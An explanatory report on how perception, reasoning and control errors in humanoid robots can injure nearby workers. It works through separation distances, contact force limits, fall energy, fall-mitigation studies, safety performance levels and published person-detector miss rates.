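# Safety risks of perception and reasoning errors in humanoid robots working alongside people

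## How humanoid robots work and where their errors arise

A humanoid robot is a machine with a torso, arms and a roughly human shape that moves on legs or a wheeled base. For now, makers mostly design them for factory and warehouse jobs such as moving bins, loading machines and sorting parts. The term is loosely defined. Melonee Wise, chief product officer of the American maker Agility Robotics in 2025, said in Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* that most people would struggle to say whether a humanoid needs legs or two arms. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, gives an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. Some models are far heavier, such as Agility's newest, Digit 5, which weighs 129 kg according to techAU's *Agility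 Robotics lifts the cage*.

A humanoid robot's legs matter more for safety than its humanlike appearance. A robot that walks on two legs is dynamically stable, meaning that it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. A wheeled robot with its battery mounted low in the base stays upright without these corrections, and Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes makers who chose wheels for that reason.

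### Why firms want a human shape, and how few robots share the floor

Workplace shelves, aisles, doorways and hand tools are designed for people of ordinary height with two arms, so a robot of similar proportions can in principle start work there without the workplace being rebuilt. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, a promotional page from one of Agility's suppliers, gives this reason for using humanoid robots, along with labour shortages. LIST's *Are humanoid robots finally leaving the lab?* (2026), from a research institute in Luxembourg, also attributes the human form to the places where the robots have to work.

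A conventional industrial robot does one job faster and more precisely than a person, so its owner can work out when it will have paid for itself. Prather and Keller call the return on a humanoid unclear, because one machine may do several tasks of different value, and they doubt that humanoids will replace purpose-built automation. A humanoid can change jobs, but many of those jobs are in places where people still work, and fences limit that flexibility. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass walls.

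A work cell is a fenced or guarded area that people may not enter while the robot runs. Conventional industrial robots work in cells, under rules that have matured over decades. Cooperative safety means that robots and people share a space without fences and without planned contact. In collaborative work, a robot and a person handle the same object. Wise made this distinction in a talk that Tech Briefs (2025) reported. Prather and Keller instead define cooperation as separate tasks done side by side, and collaboration as shared workflows, tools and decisions. The two definitions usually agree. Under both, a robot that lifts a tote while a worker walks past is cooperating, and a robot that carries one end of the tote while a worker carries the other is collaborating. They differ when a robot and a worker take turns packing the same order but never touch the same item, which is cooperation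 under Wise's definition and collaboration under Prather and Keller's. Wise's definition is more useful for safety because injury depends on contact.

Very few humanoid robots work outside fenced work cells. In 2025, Wise said that none were cooperatively safe. By September 2026, Claims Journal had reported that Agility designed Digit 5 to work near people without the barriers that all earlier versions needed, but techAU expects even early customers to wait until the first half of 2027 for it. So for now, claims that humanoids can work safely beside people are mostly about designs.

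### One tote, from sensor to motor

A legged humanoid might have to lift a plastic tote from a shelf and put it on a conveyor while a worker walks down the aisle. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, describes the system behind such a task as a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, software condenses the measurements into an estimate of the scene, a model selects an action, a controller computes commands, and motors carry them out. Then the sensors measure again.

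Cameras supply images, joint sensors measure the angles of the arms and legs, and touch sensors register contact at the fingers, each at different rates and with different delays. A reaching arm can block the camera's view, as Gao and colleagues note. A tote at chest height blocks more of it, so a worker may disappear from the images when the robot lifts one, even though every sensor is working properly.

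The software uses these measurements to estimate what is around the robot and where, such as a tote, the edge of a shelf, or a person two metres away walking left. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive explained that a robot that meets someone in an aisle must first recognise that this is a human and not a stone pillar. Even when the software identifies a person correctly, its estimate of her position can be out of date. If she walks at 1.5 metres per second and the estimate is 0.4 seconds old (both figures are illustrative), she is 60 cm from where the estimate puts her. In a perception error, the estimate is wrong because the software misses a person, detects her late, misplaces her or mistakes her for something else.

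The robot then chooses a movement. Some robots use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of steps and a free path. Others use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Suppose the robot correctly locates a worker in an aisle, but its software treats the aisle as free because it predicts that she will have walked on before the robot swings a tote out. She stops to read a label instead. This is a reasoning error, in which the robot has adequate information about its surroundings but draws the wrong conclusion or chooses an unsafe action. *ERA* (2025), a paper on training models of this sort, separates faulty inferences about the current state from faulty plans for later steps. Both count as reasoning errors, and the distinction makes no difference to the worker's safety. A VLA can also produce an action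 hallucination, a movement that the physical situation does not allow.

Learned models also make humanoids harder to predict. Mint explains that conventional industrial robots follow fixed rules and give constant results, while humanoids that do several jobs rely on statistical likelihoods. A hundred successful lifts by a humanoid are therefore weaker evidence that the next will succeed than a hundred successful welds would be for a welding arm.

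A control error occurs when the robot chooses a sound action but its body does not carry it out as intended. In *HEX* (2026), a design for humanoids that walk and handle objects, a VLA predicts arm and hand movements and sends separate lower-body commands to a whole-body controller. This controller runs at a higher frequency than the VLA, turns the commands into joint motions and uses feedback about the state of the body to keep the robot balanced. If the tote is heavier than it looked, the load can pull the robot forward, and the robot can tip into the aisle if its corrective step comes too late. Control errors can also occur in the hand. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts how an object should move while the gripper slips.

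Not every robot keeps these steps separate. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes layered designs such as LeVERB, in which a vision-language model passes compact codes to a controller. It also describes SENTINEL, which maps an instruction and the robot's sense of its own body directly to low-level actions. *OpenHLM* (2026) presents a single VLA that maps images and language to all of a humanoid's joints. Such a network may not contain a separate scene estimate that an engineer could inspect after a near miss to see whether it included the worker. Perception errors and reasoning errors are still distinct, but it becomes harder to prove which occurred.

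Even when a robot has separate modules, investigators can seldom identify the cause of a failure from its outcome alone. Gao and colleagues discuss a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The same result could come from a stale position estimate (a perception error), an unsuitable grasp (a reasoning error) or late execution (a control error). To tell these errors apart, investigators need records from inside the robot.

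### How one error sets off another

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) identifies the loss of information about uncertainty as one root cause of unsafe behaviour in robots. Small perception errors grow into unsafe movements because the software that estimates the scene does not pass the uncertainty of its estimates to the planner and the controller.

Suppose a robot carrying a full tote detects a shape in the aisle and rates it 55% likely to be a pillar and 45% likely to be a person. If the detector passes on only the label "pillar", the planner treats the shape as a fixed object and plans a path that takes the tote 20 cm from it. A planner that also received the 45% could have slowed the robot down or waited. The path would be correct for a pillar, but the shape is a worker, who takes a step. The robot brakes hard with the tote at arm's length, the load's momentum pulls it off balance,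 and the controller puts a foot into the aisle to recover. A witness would correctly report that the robot stumbled, but the first error was in what the detector passed to the planner.

Control errors can also cause perception errors, because every movement changes what the sensors can measure next. For example, a stumble can swing the camera away from a worker, leaving the worker out of view.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the links between the steps are weak. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested learned models on 30 simulated tabletop tasks. The strongest system succeeded in 52.7% of episodes that mainly demanded memory and reasoning, and in 39.0% of those that mainly demanded precise and timely movement. It succeeded in 12.0% of episodes where the result of each movement determined the next decision. If those tasks had required each ability only once, and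 independently, the expected success rate would be about 21% (0.527 × 0.390). The comparison is rough because the combined tasks involve several operations in sequence. The simulated arms also did not have to keep their balance or work near people. Still, the results are a reason for caution about any safety case that adds up good scores for separate components.

### Task software and safety controller

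Most such mistakes hurt nobody. A tote dropped onto an empty floor damages only its contents. Safety engineers therefore accept that the task software, meaning everything in the chain so far, will sometimes be wrong, and they add a second layer solely to keep those mistakes from hurting people.

That layer consists of safety functions, which are functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. One example is stopping when a person comes near. A safety controller runs these functions on separate, simpler hardware and software that works independently of the task software.

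In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe an example they built at Siemens around a Unitree G1, a small legged humanoid that moved a one-inch cube between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain, a row of light beams, guards the open side. When someone breaks a beam, a fail-safe controller sends a stop command by radio. The robot comes to a balanced standstill and stays there until an operator acknowledges the stop by hand. It also halts if the radio link drops. The light curtain and controller work independently of the robot's cameras and its choice of action, so the stop command goes out even if the task software has mistaken the worker for a pillar.

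The gain comes from multiplication. Let p be the probability that the task software makes a dangerous movement during a lift, and q the probability that the safety function fails when that happens. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an injury per lift is at most p × q. With invented values of one in a thousand for p and one in ten thousand for q, that is one lift in ten million. (Engineers grade how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously by performance levels, from a to e.)

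The combined risk is this low only if the two layers fail independently. If both rely on the same camera and glare blinds it, q is close to one just when the second layer is needed, and the combined risk rises back towards one in a thousand. Ding and colleagues had also fitted their robot with an onboard stop based on lidar, a laser distance sensor, but they left it out of their safety argument because they had not established how reliable or independent it was.

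A light curtain guards a fixed opening, but a humanoid that roams a warehouse carries its danger zone with it, so people must be detected wherever it goes. Learned models increasingly do this detection. The chip designer NVIDIA sells a safety system called Halos, which Agility is building into its detection of people. In NVIDIA's published design for cameras around a worksite, the final decision to stop runs on hardware isolated from the main AI computer, and a monitor flags blocked cameras or unfamiliar lighting so that the system can fall back to a safe state. But a learned model still detects the people, and the system may temporarily mute a vehicle's onboard safety functions when the area appears empty on camera. If the model misses a person, the safety function itself has failed, not just the task software.

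Wheeled transport robots stay safe chiefly by keeping away from things, as Wise pointed out, but a humanoid whose job is to pick things up cannot do that. Its safety layer has to distinguish a tote, which the hand should approach, from a worker's arm, which it should avoid. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, notes that overly cautious stops reduce efficiency. This gives operators a motive to make the robot less cautious.

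Cutting power makes an ordinary machine safe, but a walking humanoid falls over without it. Its protective stop, an automatic stop to prevent harm, must therefore keep the motors running and the robot upright. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. Even if the stop command is correct, a safe standstill depends on the robot's balancing software, which in their cell ran on a computer without a safety rating. A mistake in a legged humanoid's task software need not injure anyone as long as the safety controller detects the person and the balance control holds. A stable wheeled base largely removes the need for balance control.

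Even a stop that works perfectly can frighten workers and affect how much they trust the robot. A worker who sees a loaded tote swing towards her and stop at arm's length is unhurt, but she may keep clear of the robot from then on. After the tenth such stop, she may instead trust it too much.

Calculations and impact tests can show how badly a collision or fall would hurt someone. Machine tests can measure how often detectors and models err under set conditions, and experiments with people can show how an error changes trust. Factory records and accident reports show what has happened where robots work. Certification shows what a maker has proved to an outside body, and risk assessment ranks possible failures by likelihood and harm.

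## Calculations and impact tests of collisions and falls

Robot engineers first consider whether there is enough distance for a robot to always stop before a person can reach it. Impact force matters only if the robot stops too late, or if a legged robot stops in time but then falls over.

### The distance a stop needs

Speed and separation monitoring means slowing or stopping a robot so that it cannot reach a person while it is still moving. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a formula for the necessary distance in 2016, in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the formula now stands in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for building robots into workplaces. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) defines the result as the shortest permissible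 distance between any person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a worker walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards her at 1.0 metres per second. The safety system takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes at a constant rate and stops after another 0.7 seconds.

| Term | What it covers | Worked example |
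|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.3 + 0.7) = 1.60 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.35 m |
| C, Z_d, Z_r | How far a limb can reach into the sensing field before the sensor registers it, plus the uncertainty in the person's and the robot's positions | 0.35 m (assumed) |
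| S | Total | 2.60 m |

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes that the specification prescribes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s when the system does not measure the person's speed. The person's walking makes up more than half of the total distance, so each extra tenth of a second before the robot stops adds 16 cm, even if the robot hardly moves. The same survey describes a robot arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100. It needs a separation of only 0.24 m, excluding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position. That figure looks optimistic because it assumes the arm can stop from 5 m/s within 5 cm, whereas braking at a constant rate would take 25 cm. With that correction, the arm would still need only about 0.44 m.

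A perception error adds reaction time to the calculation. If the robot sees the worker half a second late, the two approach each other for another 0.5 × (1.6 + 1.0) = 1.3 m, and the necessary distance grows from 2.6 to 3.9 m. If an aisle does not have that much room, the robot has to move more slowly. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the formula for the robot's speed. With the same braking strength and the extra half second, the robot would have to slow to 0.47 m/s, less than half its original speed, to keep the necessary distance at 2.6 m.

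The outcome is worse if nobody has allowed for the delay. The worker is then 1.3 m away when the software registers her and 0.52 m away when the brakes engage. She and the robot collide about 0.2 seconds later at a relative speed of 2.3 m/s, because the robot is still moving at 0.7 m/s and she is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s.

Hartmann and colleagues also report that the new standard excludes mobile platforms. The formula therefore seems to be a benchmark rather than a binding rule for a humanoid that walks or rolls through a warehouse.

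### How hard a contact may be

ISO/TS 15066 also covers robots that may touch people, and limits the force and pressure of contact for 29 regions of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits to two sources. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against each region on 100 healthy adults and recorded the load at which pain began. Earlier recommendations from Germany's statutory accident insurers supplied reference measurements and criteria for forces that carry a low risk of minor injury.

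Both sources deal with slow contact, as when a gripper squeezes a hand against a shelf. Because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, the specification allows at least twice the slow-contact value for a blow that lasts less than half a second and leaves the body part free to recoil. It limits pressure separately because a narrow edge can hurt at a force that a flat panel would spread harmlessly.

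To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the tissue. Let m_R be the share of the robot's mass that takes part in the collision, m_H the corresponding mass of the body region, and v the speed at which they meet. At the moment of greatest compression both masses move at the same speed, and the tissue holds an energy of

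E = ½ × m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H) × v²

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/(2k). Setting this equal to the kinetic energy of the collision, with F at its limit, gives the highest speed that keeps the force within that limit.

This example of a brief blow to the chest assumes a force limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kg, which are illustrative values similar in size to those in the specification. At that limit, the tissue absorbs about 1.6 joules. A robot arm with an effective mass of 5 kg stays within the limit up to 0.84 m/s. A 129 kg humanoid that walks into someone with its whole body exceeds it above 0.32 m/s, which is slower than a stroll. In the late-detection example, where robot and worker meet at 2.3 m/s, even the 5 kg arm produces about 770 newtons, nearly three times the limit.

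That would hurt, but it would not necessarily break a rib. In the same model, a person who walks into a concrete pillar at 1.6 m/s experiences a force of 1,600 newtons, and people usually suffer only a bruise from this. The limits are based mainly on the onset of pain, so a robot can exceed them by a wide margin before it does lasting harm. They are also based on data from healthy adults. Zanella and colleagues point out that the spring model ignores any energy lost in the collision.

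Predicting injury requires data from impact experiments. According to *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), most published experiments used cadavers of older adults. Older bone generally breaks more easily, so these data probably overstate the risk to a young warehouse worker.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

IEC 60204-1, the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

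- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors at once.
- **Category 1** brakes the machine under power and cuts the power once it stands still.
- **Category 2** brakes the machine under power and leaves the power on afterwards.

A category 0 stop is the natural fallback for an arm bolted to the floor, because the brakes in its joints clamp when the current stops and its base cannot tip. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robot makers, requires an arm to hold a safe position when the power fails.

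A legged humanoid cannot meet that requirement in the same way. It slumps if its joints go slack, and it topples if brakes lock them in mid-stride. A category 1 stop only delays the fall until the power goes off, unless the robot has sat or knelt down first. A category 2 stop leaves it standing, as in the Siemens cell that Ding and colleagues built, but only while the battery, motor drives, balance sensors and balancing software all work. A fault in one of these parts is the kind of event for which an ordinary machine has a category 0 stop.

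A controlled stop also needs floor space. A common simplification treats the robot as a point mass on a weightless leg. To stop from speed v with its centre of mass at height h, the robot must place a foot about v × √(h/g) ahead of that centre, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.0 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, the foot must land 30 cm ahead. The leg needs a few tenths of a second to get there, and the spot must be free of obstacles, such as a worker's boot or a tote the robot has just dropped.

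Sitting or kneeling solves the problem more thoroughly, because a robot that is already down can lose power harmlessly. Lowering the centre of mass of a 129 kg robot by 45 cm removes about 570 joules of stored energy, which the motors have to absorb gradually. The robot needs roughly a thigh's length of clear floor in front of its feet or behind them. If the movement takes two seconds (an assumed figure), a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. Sitting down is therefore a better response to a low battery or an overheating joint than to a person stepping round a corner. The manoeuvre uses little energy, but if the fault has disconnected the battery, the robot needs a second power supply to perform it.

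### What a fall releases

In the market chapter of *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Oitzman, Prather and Little warn that if a humanoid of more than 60 kg fails completely, it will probably tumble or slump and trap whatever is underneath. They add that nearly all current models have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

A simple calculation shows the scale. Treat the robot as a rigid, uniform bar of 129 kg and 1.81 m, roughly the size reported for Digit 5, that tips over from rest about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by half its length, so the fall releases

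E = m × g × L / 2 = 129 × 9.81 × 0.905 ≈ 1,145 joules

or about 1.1 kilojoules. All of this goes into rotation, and the top of the bar reaches the floor at √(3gL), or 7.3 m/s. A hammer dropped from the same height would land at 6.0 m/s.

Oitzman, Prather and Little report an average humanoid of 66 kg and 163 cm, which would release about 530 joules in a fall, less than half as much. Its top would still land at 6.9 m/s, because landing speed in this model depends only on the robot's height, not its mass.

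A falling robot would hit a standing worker before it reached the floor. The same model gives the height and speed at which the top of the 1.81 m bar would hit the worker.

| Worker's distance from the robot's feet | Height of the blow | Speed of the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.74 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.51 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.01 m | 4.8 m/s |
| 1.81 m | Floor | 7.3 m/s |

At a distance of 1 m, the blow lands at about shoulder or face height. The end of a tipping bar strikes with a third of the bar's mass, which is 43 kg for this robot. With the chest values used earlier, the tissue would absorb about 92 joules, nearly 60 times the 1.6-joule limit. A worker who stands closer receives a slower blow but then has to bear the robot's weight. Someone crouching 1.5 m away to read a low label is at greater risk than either, because the robot hits her head at close to 5 m/s.

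The separation formula does not account for these distances. In the worked example, a separation of 2.6 m lets the robot stop about 35 cm from the worker, but it does not protect her if the robot then falls towards her. Keeping her clear of a fall as well would mean adding roughly the robot's height, for a total of about 4.4 m, which few warehouse aisles have room for.

The bar model has no knees, whereas a real robot can buckle, drop more or less straight down and reach less far. Heavy legs or a low-mounted battery would lower the centre of mass and reduce the energy, while a load held at chest height would increase it. Motors that are still running can slow a fall or drive an arm outwards. Walking forwards at 1.0 m/s adds only about 65 joules, but it makes a forward fall more likely. The model also omits the shape of the part that hits a worker. Whether that part is a smooth panel or the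 corner of a gripper may affect her injuries more than the total energy does.

### Tests with striking and falling humanoids

The most useful impact tests for bystanders are in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team, some of whom work for the Chinese robot maker EngineAI, covered a 42 kg, 1.38 m humanoid with pads of a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens within a millisecond of an impact. By the bar model, this robot releases about 280 joules in a fall, a quarter as much as a robot the size of Digit 5.

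In one experiment, researchers pushed the robot over on flat ground with pressure-sensitive film under its torso. The highest pressure on the floor was 122.8 megapascals (MPa) without pads and 71.6 MPa with them. The pads also reduced the area that received more than 50 MPa from 12 square centimetres to 0.06. In another experiment, the robot's arm struck a punching bag at the same speed and in the same place with and without pads. The pads reduced the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 MPa.

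The pads more than halved the peak pressure of the arm strike, but the padded arm still reached 8.0 MPa. This exceeds the specification's pressure limits, which engineers commonly quote as roughly 1 to 3 MPa for slow contact, and therefore about 2 to 6 MPa for a brief blow. The comparison is loose because film on a punching bag does not respond like a measuring device built to imitate flesh. Still, padding can make a robot much softer and leave it too hard for unplanned contact at that speed.

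Wang and colleagues also simulated 1,300 falls caused by pushes, power cuts, obstacles and slips. The robot mostly landed on its sides, with the impacts concentrated on the outer limbs, hips and torso panels. On the real robot, one or two hard falls without pads cracked housings and jammed motors. With pads, it kept working through more than 30 falls in a row. This benefits the owner, but it also removes one reason to prevent falls.

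Other researchers have tried to soften the fall by controlling how the robot lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two programs for the Unitree G1, a humanoid of about 35 kg. One predicts when the robot can no longer avoid a fall. The other then takes control and positions the body so that sturdy parts hit the ground first. In more than 5,000 simulated falls with starting speeds of up to 4 m/s, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons, 68.3% lower than the 4,036 newtons when the robot kept trying to walk.

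The headline figure depends on that comparison. Against a robot that relaxes its joints as it falls, the reduction was 59%. On the physical robot, Meng and colleagues measured impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts, and found it 22.1% lower than with relaxed joints. Both results can be true, because a robot that takes longer to come to rest can have a much lower peak force for a similar impulse. But the physical test does not confirm the large drop in peak force, and a bystander's injuries probably depend more on peak force than on impulse.

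The predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average. In that time a worker walking at 1.6 m/s moves 66 cm, too little to get clear of a full-size robot falling towards her. A more sensitive setting gave 0.70 seconds, but it raised the share of stable moments mistaken for falls from 0.06% to 0.16%. Even at 0.06%, a predictor that runs 50 times a second would produce nearly two false readings a minute, and each could make a stable robot drop to the floor. The rate should be lower in ordinary walking, because the test data came from robots that the researchers had deliberately disturbed. The predictor raised no false alarms in their push experiments on the real robot.

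*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) included a comparison case in which a G1's motors went to zero torque as it fell, roughly what happens when a category 0 stop cuts power. This passive collapse produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of the methods compared, with several force peaks above 400 newtons. Cutting power therefore also makes the fall harder than it has to be.

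Most of this research aims to protect the robot. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) trains a robot to fall softly while shielding its sensitive parts, and it describes earlier methods such as bending the knees, extending the arms and copying martial arts breakfalls. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why human falling techniques transfer poorly to robots. People have soft tissue that heals, and they will risk injuring an arm to protect the head, whereas a robot with a broken wrist has to stop working until it is repaired.

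A fall that protects the robot may injure the person beside it. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the G1 learned to protect its head and hands by throwing out its arms and turning its waist by up to 180 degrees. An elbow that would have stayed at a limp robot's side could hit a worker within reach. A safer program would also need to detect people and steer the fall away from them. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) cites work on a NAO, a toy-sized humanoid, that changes the direction of its fall to avoid people in front of it. This would be much harder with a 129 kg robot, and it would depend on the same perception that may have caused the fall.

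Avoiding the fall altogether would be better. In *First do not fall*, Anne, Dalin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to choose where a damaged robot should put its hand on a nearby wall. In simulation, TALOS, a 100 kg, 1.75 m humanoid, avoided more than 75% of the avoidable falls, and the method also worked on the real robot. The method needs a wall within reach and nobody between the robot and the wall.

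None of these tests measured injury. There appears to be no published test in which a full-size humanoid falls on or walks into a crash-test dummy, so harm to a person still has to be calculated from pressure on a floor. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* describes dummy crash tests with service robots and personal mobility devices, which predicted severe head injuries when the person fell to the ground after the first impact. A humanoid could therefore seriously injure someone with a push that was within the contact limits for the chest or shoulder.

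### How often a safety function may fail

Each of these protections depends on the stop command arriving. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, specifies an average rate of dangerous failures for each performance level.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour of operation |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million |
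| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard requires level d for most robots. It accepts level b only for robots with no more than 10 kg of moving mass, 50 newtons of force and a speed of 250 millimetres per second. A full-size humanoid is far outside these limits.

Dangerous failures at level d are rare for a single robot but more frequent across a fleet. A warehouse with 150 humanoids that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulates 900,000 operating hours annually. At the weak end of level d, each safety function would fail dangerously about once a year across the fleet, and at the strong end about once in eleven years. Injuries would be rarer, because someone must also be in the robot's way before the failure is found.

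These hourly rates count hardware faults that prevent the safety function from acting, such as a stuck relay or an undetected sensor channel failure. They exclude programming mistakes because the standard addresses those through rules for how developers write and test the software. They also exclude cases where a working camera and computer fail to recognise a kneeling worker, since no component has broken.

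The omitted errors can be far more frequent than hardware failures. Suppose a robot meets people 20 times an hour and its detector misses them in one meeting per million, a rate invented for this example. It would then miss someone an average of twice every 100,000 hours, which is 20 times the highest hardware failure rate that level d permits.

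## Tests of how reliably machines detect people

The one-in-a-million miss rate in the previous example was optimistic. Researchers who tested person detectors in 2025 and 2026 reported misses in about 2% to more than 80% of cases, depending on the sensor, the light and the detector. Most of these figures count single images or scans. A robot takes many images or scans as it approaches someone, so the figures probably overstate the chance that it never detects the person. How much they overstate it depends on whether the same error repeats from one image or scan to the next.

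### What each sensor detects and misses

A neural network detects people in camera images by drawing a box around each region that resembles a person and giving the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. This works only with enough light and a clear line of sight. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoids, recommends joint and force sensors to compensate for blocked views when the robot handles objects up close. Those sensors help the robot handle a slipping tote, but they detect a worker only after the robot has touched her.

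A depth sensor measures the distance to each point in its view, for example by comparing images from two cameras. It can detect an obstacle without identifying it. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (2025) describes a robot that falls back on depth readings when visual detection fails during close contact. However, *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) reports unreliable depth readings from glass doors.

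Lidar works in the dark, but fewer of its laser points hit a person who is farther away. In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) counted an average of 135 points on a person 5 to 10 metres away and only 9 at 25 to 30 metres, even with a high-resolution lidar. Simpler lidars scan a single flat plane, so one scanning at leg height registers a person as two small round objects. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) models people this way in its simulator.

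A safety-rated laser scanner also sweeps a flat plane, usually at about shin height, and triggers a stop when anything enters the protected zone. Because it does not distinguish people from objects, it cannot mistake a worker for an object, the error that early press reports blamed for a worker's death in South Korea in 2023. It misses anything that stays above or below its plane, such as an arm reaching over a low shelf. It would also stop a humanoid for every tote and table in the zone, and on a legged robot the plane tilts with each step.

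Some robots have no safety-rated sensor that works at a distance. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes laboratory tests of Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, for work in a public library. Pepper detected objects in most instances, but its camera had no safety rating, so the testers could not count collision avoidance as a protective function. This made the bumper, which responds only after contact, critical to safety.

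### The detection threshold

Detection software reports a person only if its confidence score exceeds a threshold that engineers choose. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections, in which the software fails to report a person who is there, but increases false alarms, in which it reports a person who is not there. The numbers in this table are invented for an example with 10,000 images containing one person each, 10,000 images of an empty aisle, and a camera that takes ten images a second.

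| Threshold | People missed | False alarms | Average time between false alarms in an empty aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,100 | 2 | 8 minutes |
| 0.7 | 320 | 15 | 1 minute |
| 0.5 | 90 | 110 | 9 seconds |
| 0.3 | 25 | 900 | 1 second |

At the lowest threshold, the detector still misses one person in 400, and it raises so many false alarms that a robot that stopped for each one could not move a tote off the shelf. If the operator raises the threshold to avoid these stops, the detector misses more people, which increases the risk to workers.

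Engineers can suppress brief false alarms by waiting until a detection persists. Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026), in *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, used tracking programs that report a person only after at least two matching detections and then keep that person's track through up to three missed scans. Their recordings had three scans a second, so waiting for one more scan takes a third of a second. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 53 cm in that time, so the robot's separation distance has to increase by that much.

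### Miss rates in published tests

Jayawickrama and colleagues ran the most informative test, in an industrial building. They fixed a lidar to an overhead crane, 2.94 m above the floor, and retrained five detectors on 29 scans from the site. They tested the detectors on 76 scans of ten people who were not in the training data. The threshold was 0.45, and a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the person's true position by at least 10%.

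The detector that did best within 2 m of the sensor missed 1.7% of people at that range, but 27% over the whole test area, which reached about 4.5 m. Another detector missed 15% over the whole area, and the worst missed 92%. Before retraining, the two best detectors had missed 57% and 48% over the same area, because they had been trained on street scenes recorded by a sensor at vehicle height. A humanoid's viewpoint changes whenever it bends, turns its head or squats, so good results from one camera height may not hold at another.

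Cameras have the same difficulty with unfamiliar angles. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) reports that a standard detector missed 57% of the pedestrians in one video from a raised camera and 74% in another. It concludes that missing people is a more serious problem in these views than getting their positions wrong.

Posture matters at least as much. Kramer and colleagues recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night, with lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera. They scored ten detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. It combines missed detections and false alarms over all thresholds, so it is not a miss rate. Their own detector, which used all three sensors, scored 68.0 for people walking and 18.4 for people lying down. When they removed lying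 people from the training data, every detector scored 0.3 or less on people lying down, whichever sensors it used. Most overall scores fell only modestly, so a buyer who checked only those could easily overlook the failure.

Their test did not include crouching as a separate posture, although a worker who crouches to read a low label is in particular danger from a falling robot. It also covered only people between 5 and 30 m away, but a humanoid's critical range is shorter, as in the earlier worked example, where the separation distance was 2.6 m.

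Partial views also raise miss rates. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), which analysed pedestrian detectors for cars, found that they missed people significantly more often when any one of a person's joints was hidden. The detectors also missed people more often from the side than from the front or back, and more often with their legs together than in mid-stride. All three conditions apply to a worker who stands at a shelf with her legs together, her side to the robot and a pallet hiding her knees.

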